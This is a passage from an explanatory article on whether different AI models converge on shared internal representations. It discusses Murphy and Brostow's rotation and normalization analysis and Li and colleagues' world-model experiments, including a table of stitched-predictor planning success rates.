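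Matching classes to words by name also makes the map much easier to find. The shuffled controls show that the correct pairing matters, and the success on new classes shows that the relations among classes carry over, but people supplied the pairing. A stronger test would hide the names and see whether an algorithm could recover the pairing from the two sets of vectors alone.

Evidence from networks trained without labels is mixed on how much the human categories matter. Murphy and Brostow took 14 versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. On a nearest-neighbour score, the lens vectors' agreement with language models was 0.140, below the 0.174 measured after randomizing the networks' layers. The ordinary internal vectors scored 0.215. V-JEPA 2, a video model whose main part also learned without labels, agreed with video models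 trained on labels as closely as those models agreed with one another. However, its lens vectors pass through a classifier that Meta trained on 174 labelled actions.

Some agreement between images and language doesn't depend on labelled training data. The result for DINO's internal vectors is the most relevant to the hypothesis, although researchers used human-defined classes to choose and average the photographs.

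### Why a rotation might be enough

The identifiability theorem allows two equivalent models to differ by any invertible matrix, so Murphy and Brostow ask why a rotation maps one model to another nearly as well. They point first to normalization, in which each transformer layer rescales the main internal vector to a fixed length before using it. This prevents an engineer from stretching the coordinates and compensating elsewhere.

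The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) normalize to (1, 0) and about (0.71, 0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by ten before normalizing gives (10, 0) and (10, 1), which normalize to (1, 0) and about (0.995, 0.0995). Dividing the first coordinate by ten afterward gives (0.1, 0) and about (0.0995, 0.0995). These are 0.1 and about 0.14 times the original normalized vectors, so no single adjustment to the weights can restore both. Rotations and uniform scaling do not cause this problem.

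Angles between these vectors are therefore less arbitrary than angles between output vectors in the identifiability theorem. This agrees with Yao and colleagues, who note that the freedom to stretch a model's keys and queries doesn't affect the main internal vector.

Murphy and Brostow acknowledge that normalization can't explain why two models have the same angles, because it constrains each model separately. They also prove that two sets of lens vectors differ only by a rotation and a change of scale exactly when the models' steering responses match. This result restates the agreement but doesn't explain its cause. When they replaced normalization in small image classifiers with a different operation, rotations worked as well as before. But the replacement, like normalization, permits only changes that preserve angles, so the test couldn't distinguish between the explanations.

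For the remaining step, they conjecture that models trained on different views of one world recover the same relations among concepts, but they leave testing this to future work. Shared web text could equally well produce the same relations among language models, and shared human categories could produce them between language models and classifiers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares existing models without varying their training data.

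### World models with different visual systems

In robotics, a world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such models in five simulated environments, including a maze, a block to push and a rope. Each model combined a fixed, pretrained vision network with a new six-layer predictor that learned to forecast the vision network's next output. This stage of training used no text or class labels, although one of the vision networks, SigLIP, had previously learned from captioned images.

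Li and colleagues measured how similar the predictors were by comparing nearest neighbours. In most cases, similarity dropped when the predictors first transformed the visual input and rose again with further training. This suggests that some of the agreement came from learning to predict the same environment, rather than from similarities between the vision networks. Later in training, similarity sometimes fell or levelled off.

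The predictor built on ResNet, a convolutional network, did not converge with those built on transformers. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture. But the ResNet version was also by far the worst planner in several environments, succeeding 30% of the time in one navigation task where the best versions reached about 90%, so it may have differed because it had learned less. The convolutional video network in Murphy and Brostow's study agreed well with transformers, so the difference in architecture does not always prevent convergence.

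They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small nonlinear adapters between them. The table gives the success rate of planning with the combined model.

| First half | Second half | Maze | Navigation around a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
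| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The maze results suggest that the predictors hold much of the same usable information. The wall results support this less well, since two combinations failed almost completely. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the weaker planning of the MAE version, but that version succeeded 56% of the time on its own, so its first half must contain some of the information needed for planning. Because the adapters are nonlinear, even the successful combinations don't show that the predictors share linear directions.

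The study varies how each learner observes an environment, but not what happens in it. To vary both, researchers could train one predictor on pushing blocks and another on pulling ropes, then compare them on scenes that contain both. If both predictors had a direction for, say, whether two objects are touching, and it transferred between them, neither shared text nor human labels would be an obvious explanation.
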